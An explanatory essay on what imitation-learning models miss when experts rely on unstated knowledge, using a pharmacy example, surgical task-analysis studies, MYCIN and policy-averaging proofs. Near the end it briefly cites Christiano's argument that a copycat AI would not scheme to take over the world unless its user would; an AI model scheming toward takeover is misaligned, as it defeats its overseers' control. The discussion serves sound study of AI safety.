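# Unstated background knowledge in expert demonstrations, and what models that copy experts fail to learn

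## What goes missing when a machine learns by copying an expert?

Imitation learning methods teach a machine a skill from records of an expert using it. Engineers have used them to steer cars, tie surgical knots and train chat programs. They are popular because people can often demonstrate a task long before anyone can write down the rules for it. But the records always leave out much of what the expert relies on, so a machine can copy the expert's actions without learning the knowledge that made them sensible.

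Suppose a company trains a chat model on transcripts of a few thousand conversations between a pharmacist and her customers. When a customer brings in a prescription for a penicillin antibiotic, the pharmacist checks the customer's record on a screen. If it lists no allergy, she hands over the tablets and explains when to take them. If it lists a penicillin allergy, she calls the doctor and arranges a different drug. She doesn't ask about allergies in either case because she has just read the answer. The transcripts don't include the screen, so they show a pharmacist who regularly hands out penicillin without asking whether the customer can take it, and the model learns to do the same. In an online pharmacy, without access to anyone's record, it will also recommend penicillin without asking, and some of its customers will be allergic.

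### The vocabulary of imitation

Each transcript is a demonstration, a record of what an expert observed and did, or of the questions an expert received and the answers he gave. The expert can be a person or another program, and the learner is the model that trains on the demonstrations. The learner acquires a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action for each possible observation. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes methods that try to infer the goal behind the expert's behaviour from methods that copy the behaviour directly. Direct copying is called behavioural cloning, and it trains the learner to make the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible, given what the record shows. An early success was ALVINN, a system that Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1980s. Its small neural network converted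 a 30 by 32 pixel image into a steering direction, and it drove a vehicle across North America.

Language models fit the same description. They first learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a special case of behavioural cloning, with the text so far as the observation and the next token as the action. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For a chat assistant, these are often answers that people have written to sample requests. *Learning from imitation*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, describes this step too as imitation of a human expert.

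In reinforcement learning, the learner instead tries actions, receives a reward that depends on the results, and shifts towards whatever earned more. It doesn't need an expert, but somebody has to define the reward.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about nine in ten of the claims it makes with 90% confidence are true. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

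### Gao's claim

*Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (Leo Gao, LessWrong, December 2021) generalises from cases like the pharmacist's. A human demonstrator who has information the model lacks will ask for it less often than the model should, and behavioural cloning trains the model to ask exactly as often as the human did. The model then has to produce what the human would have produced without the information the human had. The best it can do is weight the human's possible actions by how likely each value of the missing fact is, given what the model can observe. Basic probability shows that sampling an action from this mixture is equivalent to guessing the fact and then acting as if one had looked it up.

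The model also learns to copy the expert's confidence. The pharmacist sounds sure because she has read the patient's record, and in the transcripts she sounds sure every time she dispenses penicillin. The model has no examples of a pharmacist admitting that she doesn't know.

Gao thought the worst part was that the failure is silent. Suppose the company foresees the problem and adds each customer's record to the model's input, both in training and afterwards. The model can then account for allergies. But someone has to think of everything the pharmacist relies on, which Gao considered very impractical because people leave so much implicit. If they forget something, the model gives no sign and will, in Gao's words, "silently roll the dice". A human trainee who lacked the same information would hesitate or ask a question, and the supervisor would find out that something was missing.

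The cloned model may be perfectly calibrated as a predictor of what the pharmacist would say next. If it gives a reply a probability of 90%, she may well give that reply nine times in ten. The model becomes miscalibrated when somebody uses its predictions as actions. A forecast of what a well-informed person would do then becomes a decision by a system that isn't well informed, and the model's confidence no longer tracks the chance that the decision is right.

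Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an undated essay from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, considers an AI that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Christiano does not consider it too serious an objection that the human has inputs the machine lacks, because the machine can predict the human's behaviour from its own sensor data. This is correct about prediction, but it doesn't address what happens when the machine acts on a prediction made without the missing input. Gao's position seems stronger here, at least where asking was possible and the expert had no need to ask.

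CeSIA applies Gao's argument to chat models under the name "confident incorrectness" and adds something like a motive, saying that the model makes up facts because they help it reach human performance with less than human knowledge. This addition is misleading because behavioural cloning trains a model only to match the demonstrations, which leads it to guess whether or not guessing helps anybody.

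### Facts, common sense and ability

"Knowing more" covers several different advantages, and they don't all have the same cure.

The entry on the pharmacist's screen is a fact about one customer that general education wouldn't supply, so the learner has to look it up or ask. Osa and colleagues describe a similar problem with a robot. A person demonstrates a movement around an obstacle that the robot's sensors don't detect, and the robot learns to make the same detour even when nothing is in the way. They add that a person handling objects often has much richer sensory information than the robot learning from the demonstration, so such mismatches are not unusual.

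Gao began with the example of common sense, the general knowledge of the everyday world that speakers assume everyone has. A customer who mentions that the medicine is for a daughter starting nursery on Monday has told the pharmacist roughly how old the child is, so the pharmacist chooses syrup over tablets without asking. A learner that doesn't know the age at which children start nursery ought to ask, but it won't, because the pharmacist didn't. Unlike the allergy, this is something the learner could pick up from other sources, such as other text. Once it had, it would be right not to ask, just as the pharmacist was.

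An expert can also outperform a learner that has the same information. Gao gives the example of a task with an optional calculator, where using it slightly reduces the reward. Someone quick at mental arithmetic seldom uses it. A model that clones this person will seldom use it either, and if its arithmetic is worse, it will make mistakes that the calculator would have prevented. Gao calls the underlying condition logical uncertainty, which is doubt about what follows from facts one already has. In the pharmacy, this would arise when working out a child's dose. The transcript may include both the child's weight and the milligrams per kilogram, while the pharmacist multiplied them mentally. Adding more facts to the transcript would not help a learner that multiplies badly.

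Christiano's main objection to mimicry is also about ability. In his example, a person stacks blocks and succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds. In the rest, the pile collapses after the second block. A robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs ten seconds. It can also fail in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failure. If the robot is scored by how often its behaviour matches the person's, stacking slowly scores zero because the person never does it, while failing every time matches the person in one trial out of twenty. By this measure, and by others that Christiano lists, the robot copies the person best by always failing, even though the person nearly always succeeds.

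An actual training run need not end this way, and Christiano concludes that the outcome will depend on how the system approximates a target it cannot hit. But the demonstrations never show slow, successful stacking, which is what we want from the robot, just as the pharmacy demonstrations never include the question about allergies. In both cases, the learner should do something that the expert never needs to do and so never demonstrates.

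### When the learner knows more

The model can also have more background knowledge than the expert it copies. Suppose a pharmacist is unsure about medicines in pregnancy. She asks a customer several questions, looks something up, and then refers the customer to a doctor anyway. A model that has learned the whole literature could answer at once, but if it copies her exactly, it will ask the same questions, look up the same thing and refer the customer too. Gao describes the general pattern, in which the model collects information it doesn't need, then discards it, and so makes as poor a decision as the human.

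A robot can also have information that its human teacher lacks. Osa and colleagues point out that a robot may record sensory information more accurately and at a higher rate than a person can. They add that someone who guides a robot's arm by hand may teach it a poor grasp if he doesn't see the robot's sensor data.

Gao thought this less dangerous than overconfidence, which is surely right for the pharmacy, where a needless referral takes up an afternoon and an allergic reaction can kill. But Gao noted that the model wastes resources, and that people who watch it may underestimate what it knows. The two failures also have different causes. A learner that knows less than the expert can't reproduce the expert's policy because it lacks something the policy depends on, while a learner that knows more goes wrong by reproducing the policy exactly. One model may well do both, asking too little in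 subjects where its demonstrators were strong and too much where they were weak.

### Compounding errors are a separate problem

The better-known weakness of behavioural cloning is that errors compound. When a cloned driver strays slightly towards the edge of the road, it sees a view that no demonstration covers, because the expert never strayed, and its next steering command is worse than the last. Suppose the learner has a 1% chance of slipping at each step and never recovers from a slip. On average, it will spend about half a step off the road in a ten-step drive and about 37 steps in a hundred-step drive, so making the drive ten times as long increases the time off the road about seventyfold.

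The standard remedy, called DAgger, is to let the learner act and have the expert mark the right action in each situation the learner reaches. Even without it, the problem may be milder than researchers long believed. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that with the usual logarithmic loss (a penalty that grows as the learner gives the expert's action less probability), the number of demonstrations needn't grow with the length of the task. The proof assumes that the total reward stays within a fixed range, that the complexity of the set of policies open to the learner stays under control, and that this set includes the expert's own policy. They also trained learners on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. The learner's shortfall against the expert did not increase with task length, and in the game it shrank slightly.

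This work mostly assumes, openly or tacitly, that the learner sees what the expert sees. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) point this out about many earlier methods, including DAgger, in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*. They coined the term "imitation gap" for the difference between the expert's policy and the best copy that a learner who observes less can make. The pharmacy model shows this gap in its first conversation, with the kind of customer the pharmacist served every day, so drift isn't the cause. Having the pharmacist mark its conversations might not help either, because if she has the record on screen while she marks them, she will see nothing wrong with the missing question.

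Missing information may well make drift worse, however. A learner that can't see the screen doesn't meet Foster and colleagues' condition, because no rule based on the customer's words alone reproduces what the pharmacist does. Rohatgi and colleagues study what happens when the condition fails, which they say may happen in robotics because of partial observability or privileged information (information that only the expert has). They prove that any training objective that adds up a loss step by step can then do worse than the best available model by a factor proportional to the sequence's length. Even if the drift were fixed, the learner would only match the best copy of the pharmacist it could achieve, which still wouldn't ask about allergies.

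### The models Gao had in mind

Gao wrote that the problem "definitely happens" in GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models that OpenAI released in 2019 and 2020. The supporting evidence is that both models hallucinate, which many papers had documented by then. This is weak evidence for the mechanism, because a model may invent facts for other reasons. To show that a model invents facts because it copied better-informed people, researchers would have to vary what those people knew and see whether the inventions change as well.

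Gao also expected the problem to persist in models of superhuman ability, because nothing in behavioural cloning encourages calibration. Reinforcement learning does encourage it, since a consistently overconfident agent gets less reward. Developers were already combining the two methods in 2021, cloning first and then using reinforcement learning, and Gao left open whether the combination would have the faults of both, one or neither. Today's assistants are trained with a broadly similar mixture, so an argument about pure cloning can't settle how far they share the problem, and researchers have to test them to find out.

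## What do experts leave out, and why?

The pharmacist doesn't ask about allergies because she has just read the answer on her screen. Her transcripts have other gaps, for different reasons. She tells a customer to take one tablet three times a day, but doesn't tell him not to share them with his wife, who has the same cough, because she takes it for granted that he shouldn't. She hands over a sealed box without comparing the tablets inside with the label, a check she stopped making years ago because she never found the wrong ones. When the baker from across the road wants something for a fever, she sells him paracetamol without considering malaria, because she has seen him at work every day this month. She would have considered it if he had just come back from Ghana.

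Unsaid facts, unasked questions, skipped checks and unconsidered alternatives aren't equally easy to spot. Another pharmacist who read the transcripts might wonder why nobody mentions allergies. She would have no reason to think of malaria, because the transcripts would read the same whether her colleague had silently dismissed it or never thought of it. The transcripts also leave out checks that the pharmacist did make, such as the glance at the screen, and a learner can't tell those from skipped checks.

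### What the listener already knows

Much of what experts leave out is what any cooperative speaker would leave out. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He argued that people can talk efficiently because each assumes that the other is cooperating, and he set out maxims that a cooperative speaker follows. His maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. In one of his examples, a motorist has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The passer-by doesn't add that the garage sells petrol, or that he believes it to be open. The motorist can infer both, because otherwise the remark would have been pointless.

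Grice wondered whether saying too much was a fault or only a waste of time, but he noted that it can mislead, because listeners look for a point in the extra information. If the pharmacist told a customer not to put the tablets in his ear, the customer would wonder why she thought he needed telling.

How much an expert needs to say therefore depends on who is listening. The pharmacist fits her words to the customer, an adult who has taken tablets before. The model that later trains on those words is an audience she never had in mind. Writers make similar assumptions about their readers, so text mentions the unusual more often than the ordinary, a tendency researchers call reporting bias.

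Grice's maxim is about what people say, but people are similarly sparing with questions, because asking one implies that the answer is in doubt. A doctor who asks a mother how much alcohol her six-year-old drinks will alarm her, so he doesn't ask unless he has reason to suspect that the child drinks.

### Skill without words

Experts leave out some knowledge that they would willingly share because they can't put it into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually can't say how. He had earlier analysed how cyclists stay upright in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side. For a given lean, the curvature of the turn must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so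 a slower bicycle needs a tighter turn. Few cyclists know this rule, and Polanyi pointed out that learning it wouldn't teach anyone to ride.

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins found something similar among physicists. He followed British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of carbon dioxide laser, which a Canadian laboratory had already made to work. The design was in print, but Collins found no laboratory that had succeeded from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in touch with people who had a working laser. Contact with a go-between who had never built one was not enough.

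In the laser laboratories Collins studied, one electrical lead had to be short for the laser to work. Builders who copied the layout of a working laser could get this right without knowing that it mattered, so they had no reason to mention it to anyone else. Some scientists also withheld information out of rivalry, answering a visitor's questions but volunteering nothing. The study covered only a few laboratories and didn't test whether much fuller instructions would have been enough. Collins showed that the physicists' written accounts left out something essential, but not that it was impossible to write down.

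Psychologists usually explain experts' omissions by how practice changes memory. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) summarise this account in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*. A beginner relies on declarative knowledge, or conscious knowledge of facts. With practice, this becomes procedural knowledge of how to do the task, which works faster and largely outside awareness. The steps blend together, so an expert who tries to list them leaves some out.

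### Misjudging the novice

An expert who can put a fact into words may still not realise that anyone needs to hear it. The economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber named this problem in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989). In their experiment, one group forecast companies' earnings from past figures. A second group saw the actual earnings and had to predict the first group's forecasts. The second group would have done best to ignore the actual earnings, but its predictions leaned towards them. When people could trade on their judgments in a market, the bias fell by about half.

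Mitchell Nathan and Kenneth Koedinger studied a related error in teachers, which they called the expert blind spot. In *An Investigation of Teachers' Beliefs of Students' Algebra Development* (2000), they had 105 mathematics teachers rank problems by how hard students would find them. Teachers tended to expect equations to be easier than the same problems in words, but students starting algebra often find the word problems easier. High-school teachers, who had the most mathematical training, predicted students' performance least accurately, and middle-school teachers predicted it most accurately. Nathan and Koedinger suspected that textbooks, which usually put equations first, also contributed to the error, so training may not be the whole explanation.

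Asking experts for more detail should help with some of these causes more than others. An expert who leaves things out only to save the listener's time should say more to a beginner when asked for every detail. The request should help less if the expert's skill has become automatic, or if the expert can't imagine what a beginner doesn't know. Studies of surgeons come close to testing this.

### How much surgeons leave out

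These studies use cognitive task analysis, a set of methods for drawing out the thinking behind a skill, usually through structured interviews. An analyst goes through the task with the expert and asks what the expert was deciding at each point. This produces a list of steps and decisions that researchers can compare with what the expert said unprompted.

Sullivan and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons teaching a colonoscopy to junior doctors, who had little experience of the procedure and only watched. The surgeons were known in their department as outstanding teachers, and the team told them to think aloud and describe the steps and decisions as thoroughly as possible. An analyst then interviewed the surgeons, and the team made one list of 26 essential steps and another of decisions, such as how hard one can push without causing harm.

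The most thorough surgeon mentioned 61% of the steps, and the other two mentioned 46% and 50%. When the team counted only the steps each surgeon explained how to do, the shares fell to 50%, 30% and 26%. For decisions, the shares were 43%, 25% and 38%. Even the best of the three left out more than half of the decisions, in front of beginners and under instructions to leave out nothing, so politeness can't explain much of the omission.

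The study's weak point is its standard for comparison. Sullivan and colleagues found no published standard for a colonoscopy, so they built their lists from interviews with the same three surgeons, all conducted by one analyst. They also report 14 items on the decision list in some places and 16 in others.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations of experts* (2014) has a better measure of what experts omit. Three experts were filmed teaching cricothyrotomy, which makes an emergency opening through the front of the neck into the airway. The researchers interviewed three more surgeons before settling on a "gold standard" list of 46 items. On average, the teachers omitted 71% of the items of clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time. But the list included only five decisions,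 so each one changes a surgeon's decision score by 20 percentage points.

In the third study, *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (2012), Clark, Pugh and colleagues asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a temporary shunt in the femoral artery, the main artery of the thigh, during an emergency. Four described the procedure from memory, five had instruments and visual aids, and one went through a full interview. The surgeons who worked from memory left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. The researchers appear to have counted omissions by comparing each description with the tenth surgeon's interview, which an eleventh surgeon approved. If so, we would expect the interview to come out as the most complete description, and some of the "omissions" may be places where other surgeons work differently.

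Some writers nevertheless apply the 70% figure to experts in general. Yates, Feldon and Clark, in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills for research*, state it for complex tasks of any kind, and *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* repeats it for medical experts at large. The three surgical studies can't support so broad a claim, because their figures for unaided description come from ten surgeons at most and the research groups overlap. Small samples are traditional in this field, but larger ones are possible. Militello, Salwei and colleagues, in *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, adapted the interviews to a study of 102 anaesthesiologists.

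Experts in other fields probably leave things out too, since practice also makes their skills automatic. The exact percentage almost certainly doesn't generalise, because it depends on how finely the analyst divides the task. It also measures only what the surgeons said. Video would show a surgeon positioning the patient even if he didn't mention it, but not his decision that the bowel was clean enough to go on. The missing decisions therefore matter more than the missing steps for a model that copies experts.

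### What MYCIN's rules left out

Experts also leave things out when they deliberately write down their knowledge with programmers' help. In the 1970s, physicians and programmers at Stanford hand-wrote the rules for MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. Each rule linked some facts about the patient to a conclusion. MYCIN worked well within its field. John McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, reports that it scored better than practising physicians, and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease when those specialists had to work the way it did.

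William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in 1975 and later tried to teach medical students with its rules. One rule said not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. (In Clancey (1993), *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, the age is seven.) He recalls that he knew what all the words meant but still couldn't understand why the rule was correct. It is correct because the drug settles in growing bones and can permanently blacken the child's teeth. Clancey points out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, that the rule contains none of this. Wallis and Shortliffe found the same gap in a rule for combining two antibiotics, which didn't mention that the drugs work better together against a certain serious infection.

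Clancey doubted that the physicians had reasoned from teeth to prescription and then written down only the conclusion. When his team asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, very often they couldn't, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't reporting steps they had consciously taken. His explanation is that the steps in between are the same for nearly every patient, so a doctor doesn't need to go through them each time.

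The unstated reasons behind a rule matter when a case is unusual. A doctor who knows that a rule is there to prevent stained teeth also knows when to break it, because an infection might kill the child and stained teeth won't. Clancey gives another example, a fungal meningitis that people normally caught by travelling to California's San Joaquin Valley. It once appeared in San Francisco Bay Area patients who hadn't been to the valley, because freak winds had carried the organism to them. Someone who understood how the infection spreads could work that out, but a program that only linked the disease to travel could not.

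The rules also had to make up for MYCIN's lack of everyday knowledge. MYCIN checked a rule's conditions in order and asked the doctor about any it couldn't settle from the information it already had. One rule linked alcoholism to particular causes of meningitis, but it first checked that the patient was over 17. Age has no medical role in this rule. Clancey and Letsinger explain in *NEOMYCIN* that the age condition is there to prevent MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. The order mattered because the rule failed for a ten-year-old at the age condition, before MYCIN reached the one about alcoholism.

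Clancey calls such a condition a screening clause, and he found others. In one rule, a question about surgery came before a question about neurosurgery. Another rule checked that a blood count had been done before it used the number of white cells. MYCIN did not record why the order mattered, so anyone who rearranged the conditions could have brought the absurd questions back. Clancey also noted that the assumption about age could be wrong, since some teenagers drink.

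MYCIN and the cloned pharmacist lack the same kind of knowledge, but the gap is easier to notice in MYCIN. MYCIN displayed a question whenever its rules needed a fact, so its programmers had to add conditions to suppress questions a doctor wouldn't ask. When an absurd question appeared on the screen, a doctor could notice it and a programmer could fix it. The cloned pharmacist leaves out the questions that its demonstrations leave out, so nothing on the screen shows that a question is missing.

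MYCIN could fail silently too. If a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, McCarthy writes, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, McCarthy explains that cholera damages the intestines and the patient loses fluid while the drug is working. MYCIN did not predict the effects of its treatments. The doctors who supplied its rules had considered those effects, but only their resulting recommendations went into the program.

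McCarthy's complaint was that MYCIN couldn't detect the limits of its competence. It was built for blood infections and meningitis, so cholera wasn't quite a fair test of it as a specialist. When a doctor named a bacterium it had no entry for, it returned "unrecognized response", which at least warned him. For cholera, however, it produced a normal-looking prescription. McCarthy thought that a physician would know to treat the diarrhoea as well, and that MYCIN did reasonably well as long as its user had common sense. The missing knowledge therefore did no harm while the user could supply it, but an online pharmacy that runs on a cloned model may have nobody who can.

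### Writing common sense down

The obvious response was to write the missing knowledge down. McCarthy gives some idea of how much there would be. If he spilled the glass of water on his podium, everyone in the room would know that the water wouldn't splash ten feet, though few could solve the equations for its motion. They also wouldn't expect his body to stick out two feet at the back, even if they couldn't see that side of him. A more advanced MYCIN might need to include the fact that patients won't take a nasty medicine unless somebody convinces them they need it.

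The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began the largest such attempt, Cyc, in Texas in 1984. The name comes from "encyclopedia", and his staff were to write down what the author of an encyclopedia article assumes readers already know, such as that people who have died stay dead. They entered these facts by hand in a formal language so that a program could draw conclusions from them.

The textbook *Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016) retells a well-known story about Cyc and a man called Fred, who was shaving with an electric razor. Cyc had the fact that people contain no electrical parts. It treated Fred and his razor as a single thing that did contain some, and asked whether he was still a person while he was shaving. Like MYCIN's screening clauses, the story shows how one missing fact can lead a system from several correct facts to nonsense.

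In the 1980s, Lenat estimated that writing down common sense would take something like 250,000 rules. His system, Cyc, eventually held many millions of assertions. It found commercial users, but it never held enough to learn most of the rest by reading, as he had hoped it would. Cyc's history suggests that nobody can say in advance how long such a list must be, or tell when it is finished, though it doesn't prove that common sense is impossible to write down.

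The tetracycline rule raises the same difficulty on a small scale. Clancey notes that its explanation can always go one level deeper, from stained teeth to how the drug binds in bone to the theory of chemical bonds. How much readers need depends on what they already know and what they want to do with the explanation, so an expert can't supply a complete one.

Adding detail can also make a program worse. NEOMYCIN, the successor to MYCIN that Clancey helped build, followed the principle of asking broad questions before narrow ones. Clancey considered replacing this principle with the exact conditions that justify it, such as the doctor being in a hurry and the finding being rare. The program would then have needed information on how rare each finding was and whether the doctor was in a hurry, and it would not have applied the principle in other cases where it might have helped.

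### Unstated or hard to state

Experts leave out both the rationale for the tetracycline rule and the way a cyclist steers, but for different reasons. The rule can be explained in one sentence, even if many of the physicians who followed it couldn't have given that explanation. The formula for steering a bicycle also fits in one sentence, but hearing it isn't enough to enable someone to ride.

An expert's silence about something is poor evidence that it can't be put into words. Sullivan and colleagues' claim that experts have "literally lost access" to the steps they leave out seems too strong, because the researchers' own lists came from interviews with the surgeons who had left those steps out. In *The use of cognitive task analysis*, prompting during the interview raised the share of the 46 items that surgeons described from 44% to 66%, so they evidently still had access to much of what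 they hadn't said. The remaining third might be knowledge they couldn't express, or items that only other surgeons thought important.

Telling male from female day-old chicks is a standard example of a skill that experts can't explain. Yet LearnLab's *Cognitive task analysis* cites a 1987 study in which Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar analysed the task and brought novices close to expert level with brief instruction. The novices were tested on photographs, so the study doesn't show that they could have sorted live chicks at a professional's speed. But once someone had worked out what to look for, a few words were enough to describe it.

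Clancey came to think that even this way of putting it was misleading. As a young researcher, he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He later thought he should have labelled them as the team's representations of what three particular doctors knew. On his later view, knowledge isn't a set of items that an interviewer can transfer from one person to another. Part of it is knowing where a classification of diseases came from, who disputes it and when it misleads. If he is right, some of what is missing from a record was never a separate item that the expert could have included. That is hard to dispute for an experienced doctor's judgment, but it hardly applies to the blackened teeth, a plain fact that somebody left out.

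Where knowledge is merely unstated, someone can interview the expert, or the learner may find it in a textbook. Where it is hard to state, more talk won't help much. Collins's physicists needed contact with people who had a working laser, and a novice cyclist needs to practice on a bicycle. Demonstrations can convey this kind of knowledge, which is why ALVINN could learn to steer from a human driver without anyone writing down the rules of steering. A recording of a surgeon's hands, with force sensors, may convey how hard he pushes better than he could describe it. But it won't show why he stopped, which he could have explained in a sentence.

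## What does a learner do when it copies someone who knows more?

A learner trained on recordings of the surgeon will also stop pushing now and then, because he did. But it has no access to his reasons, so something else must determine when it stops. A short probability calculation shows what determines this, even when training goes as well as possible.

### The best copy is an average

We write o for what the learner observes, z for the hidden information and a for the action. In the pharmacy, o is the customer's request, z is the allergy entry on the screen, and a is what the pharmacist does next. Her policy, p(a|o,z), depends on both the request and the entry, but the transcripts contain only o and a.

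Take all the transcripts in which customers made the same request. Some of these customers were allergic and others weren't, in proportions p(z|o). The share of transcripts in which the pharmacist took action a is therefore

p(a|o) = Σ p(a|o,z) p(z|o), summed over every possible z.

Let q(a|o) be the learner's policy. Behavioural cloning penalises the learner by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each recorded action, so its average penalty over these transcripts is −Σ p(a|o) log q(a|o), summed over the actions. Gibbs' inequality shows that this penalty is smallest when q equals p. The clone with the lowest penalty therefore takes each action as often as the pharmacist took it after that request, whatever her reasons were.

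The formula also describes a procedure of drawing a value of z at random from p(z|o), then acting as the pharmacist would have acted after reading that value on her screen. Anyone who did this would take each action with probability p(a|o), just like the clone. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* bases its argument on this equivalence. The clone's behaviour has the same statistics as guessing, even if the network contains no explicit guess about the customer.

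Weihs and colleagues proved a general version, which they call policy averaging. They represent the learner's limited view by a function f that turns the full state of the world, S, into an observation. The best clone's policy at an observation o is then the average of the expert's policies over all the states that look like o:

π_clone(o) = E[π_expert(S) | f(S) = o].

The proof uses the argument above, with states in place of allergies. It assumes that the learner can represent any policy based on its observations and that training finds the best one. Neither assumption fully holds in practice, but a bigger network or a longer training run only brings the learner closer to the average.

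The weights in this average come from the training data. If one in ten customers was allergic at the pharmacy that supplied the transcripts, the clone will act as if one in ten were allergic everywhere, even in an allergy clinic.

The expert's extra knowledge does no harm if it never changes what the expert does. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) gives the condition that, given what the learner observes, the expert's action must not depend on anything else the expert sees. The pharmacist's screen probably lists addresses too, and the clone loses nothing by not seeing them. But if two situations look the same to the learner and the expert acts differently in them, the learner can't match the expert in both.

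The learner may also be able to work out what the expert knew. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) cites a driving program that learned by copying another program that had access to the exact layout of the scene. The learner had only a camera, but it did well because it could work out the layout from the image. By contrast, a learner can't work out a customer's allergy from a request that doesn't mention it.

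### The pharmacy in numbers

Suppose one customer in ten is allergic to drug A. The pharmacist reads the record and never asks. She gives A to the customers who can take it and a substitute, B, to those who can't. Giving A to an allergic customer has a penalty of 100, in units that combine harm and expense. Giving B to anyone else has a penalty of 5, because B works less well. Asking a question has a penalty of 1, and customers always know the answer.

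The clone can't see the record, so it gives A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, regardless of the customer. In 9% of visits an allergic customer gets A, and in another 9% a customer who doesn't need B gets it. The expected loss is 0.09 × 100 + 0.09 × 5, or 9.45 per visit.

| Policy | Expected cost per visit |
|---|---|
| Read the record, as the pharmacist does | 0 |
| Ask every customer, then choose | 1 |
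| Give everyone B | 4.5 |
| Clone the pharmacist | 9.45 |
| Give everyone A | 10 |

The clone does barely better than a rule of giving everyone penicillin. Developers often set a language model to produce its most probable output instead of drawing one at random, and with that setting the clone would always give penicillin.

The training loss does not reveal the fault. The clone's loss is 0.15 bits whenever the pharmacist gave A and 3.32 bits whenever she gave B, which averages 0.469 bits per decision, the lowest any learner can reach without the record. An engineer who sees the loss level off there will correctly conclude that the learner has got everything it can from the transcripts. The loss would level off at the same point if the pharmacist had given B to one customer in ten at random.

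In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) prove that, in general, the distance between the best learner and the expert equals the conditional mutual information between the action and the hidden information z, given o. This measures how much better one could predict the action from z and o together than from o alone. The pharmacist's choice of drug depends entirely on the allergy, so the distance in that example is the full 0.469 bits.

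Training also penalizes the learner for asking about allergies. A learner that asked half its customers about them and otherwise copied the pharmacist would give half as much probability to everything she did, so its loss would rise by one bit, to 1.469. A learner that always asked would keep its customers far safer, but its loss would be infinite.

Adding a few questions to the transcripts would help only slightly. Suppose the record is blank in 5% of visits, and the pharmacist asks about allergies then. The clone can now learn how to ask and what to do with the answer. But it can't see which records are blank, so it asks a random 5% of customers and guesses for the rest. If allergies are equally common among customers with blank records, its expected cost falls only to 9.03. The clone should ask every customer because it never sees a record, but it has learned to ask only as often as the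 pharmacist needed to.

### A good forecaster and a bad pharmacist

The clone assigns A a probability of 90%, and the pharmacist gives A in 90% of such visits, so its forecast of her choices is perfectly calibrated, but it serves customers less well than she does.

In the transcripts, every customer who got B was allergic, and the pharmacist may well have mentioned it: "I see you're allergic to penicillin, so I've arranged something else." The clone will say the same to a random tenth of its customers, nine in ten of whom will have no such allergy. It will give the rest A with the same assurance as the pharmacist, whose assurance was always justified, but one in ten of them will be allergic.

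The clone's probabilities still reflect its uncertainty, but the customer sees only one drug and one confident sentence. Someone who inspected the probabilities before the clone drew an action would see the 90 to 10 split and might take it as a warning, though the split could also mean that the pharmacist had no firm preference.

The clone mentions allergies to a tenth of its customers because the pharmacist did. The costs above also show that the invented allergy can't be a means of reaching human performance, which is how CeSIA explains it. A clone trying to match the pharmacist's performance would ask about allergies, and every customer would then get the drug she would have given. Even giving everyone B would cost less than half as much as what the clone does.

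The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the model invented facts to perform better, giving it an easy way to look them up should stop it from inventing them. A clone will use a search button only as often as the expert did, even if using it more would greatly improve its performance.

### Copying as a safety measure

Some people have hoped that copying would make AI safe. In an essay on Arbital, Christiano says the main attraction of a "copycat" AI is the apparent guarantee that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". For instance, it wouldn't scheme to take over the world unless its user would. Christiano considers the approach more sensible than it first appears because this guarantee is simple and easy to understand.

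The pharmacy clone shows one weakness in the guarantee. Both drugs it gives out are drugs the pharmacist gives out too. But the clone gives penicillin to nine out of ten customers with a recorded allergy, and she would never give it to any of them. An action that is harmless in most situations that look the same to the clone can be deadly in one of them.

Christiano rejected the guarantee for a different reason: the machine may be unable to complete the person's actions. In his example, the block-stacking robot copies a faster person best by always failing. One measure that gives this result is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Calculated from the robot's side, it is infinite for any robot that sometimes does something the person never does, such as stacking slowly. For a robot that always fails, it is 4.3 bits, which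 is bad but finite.

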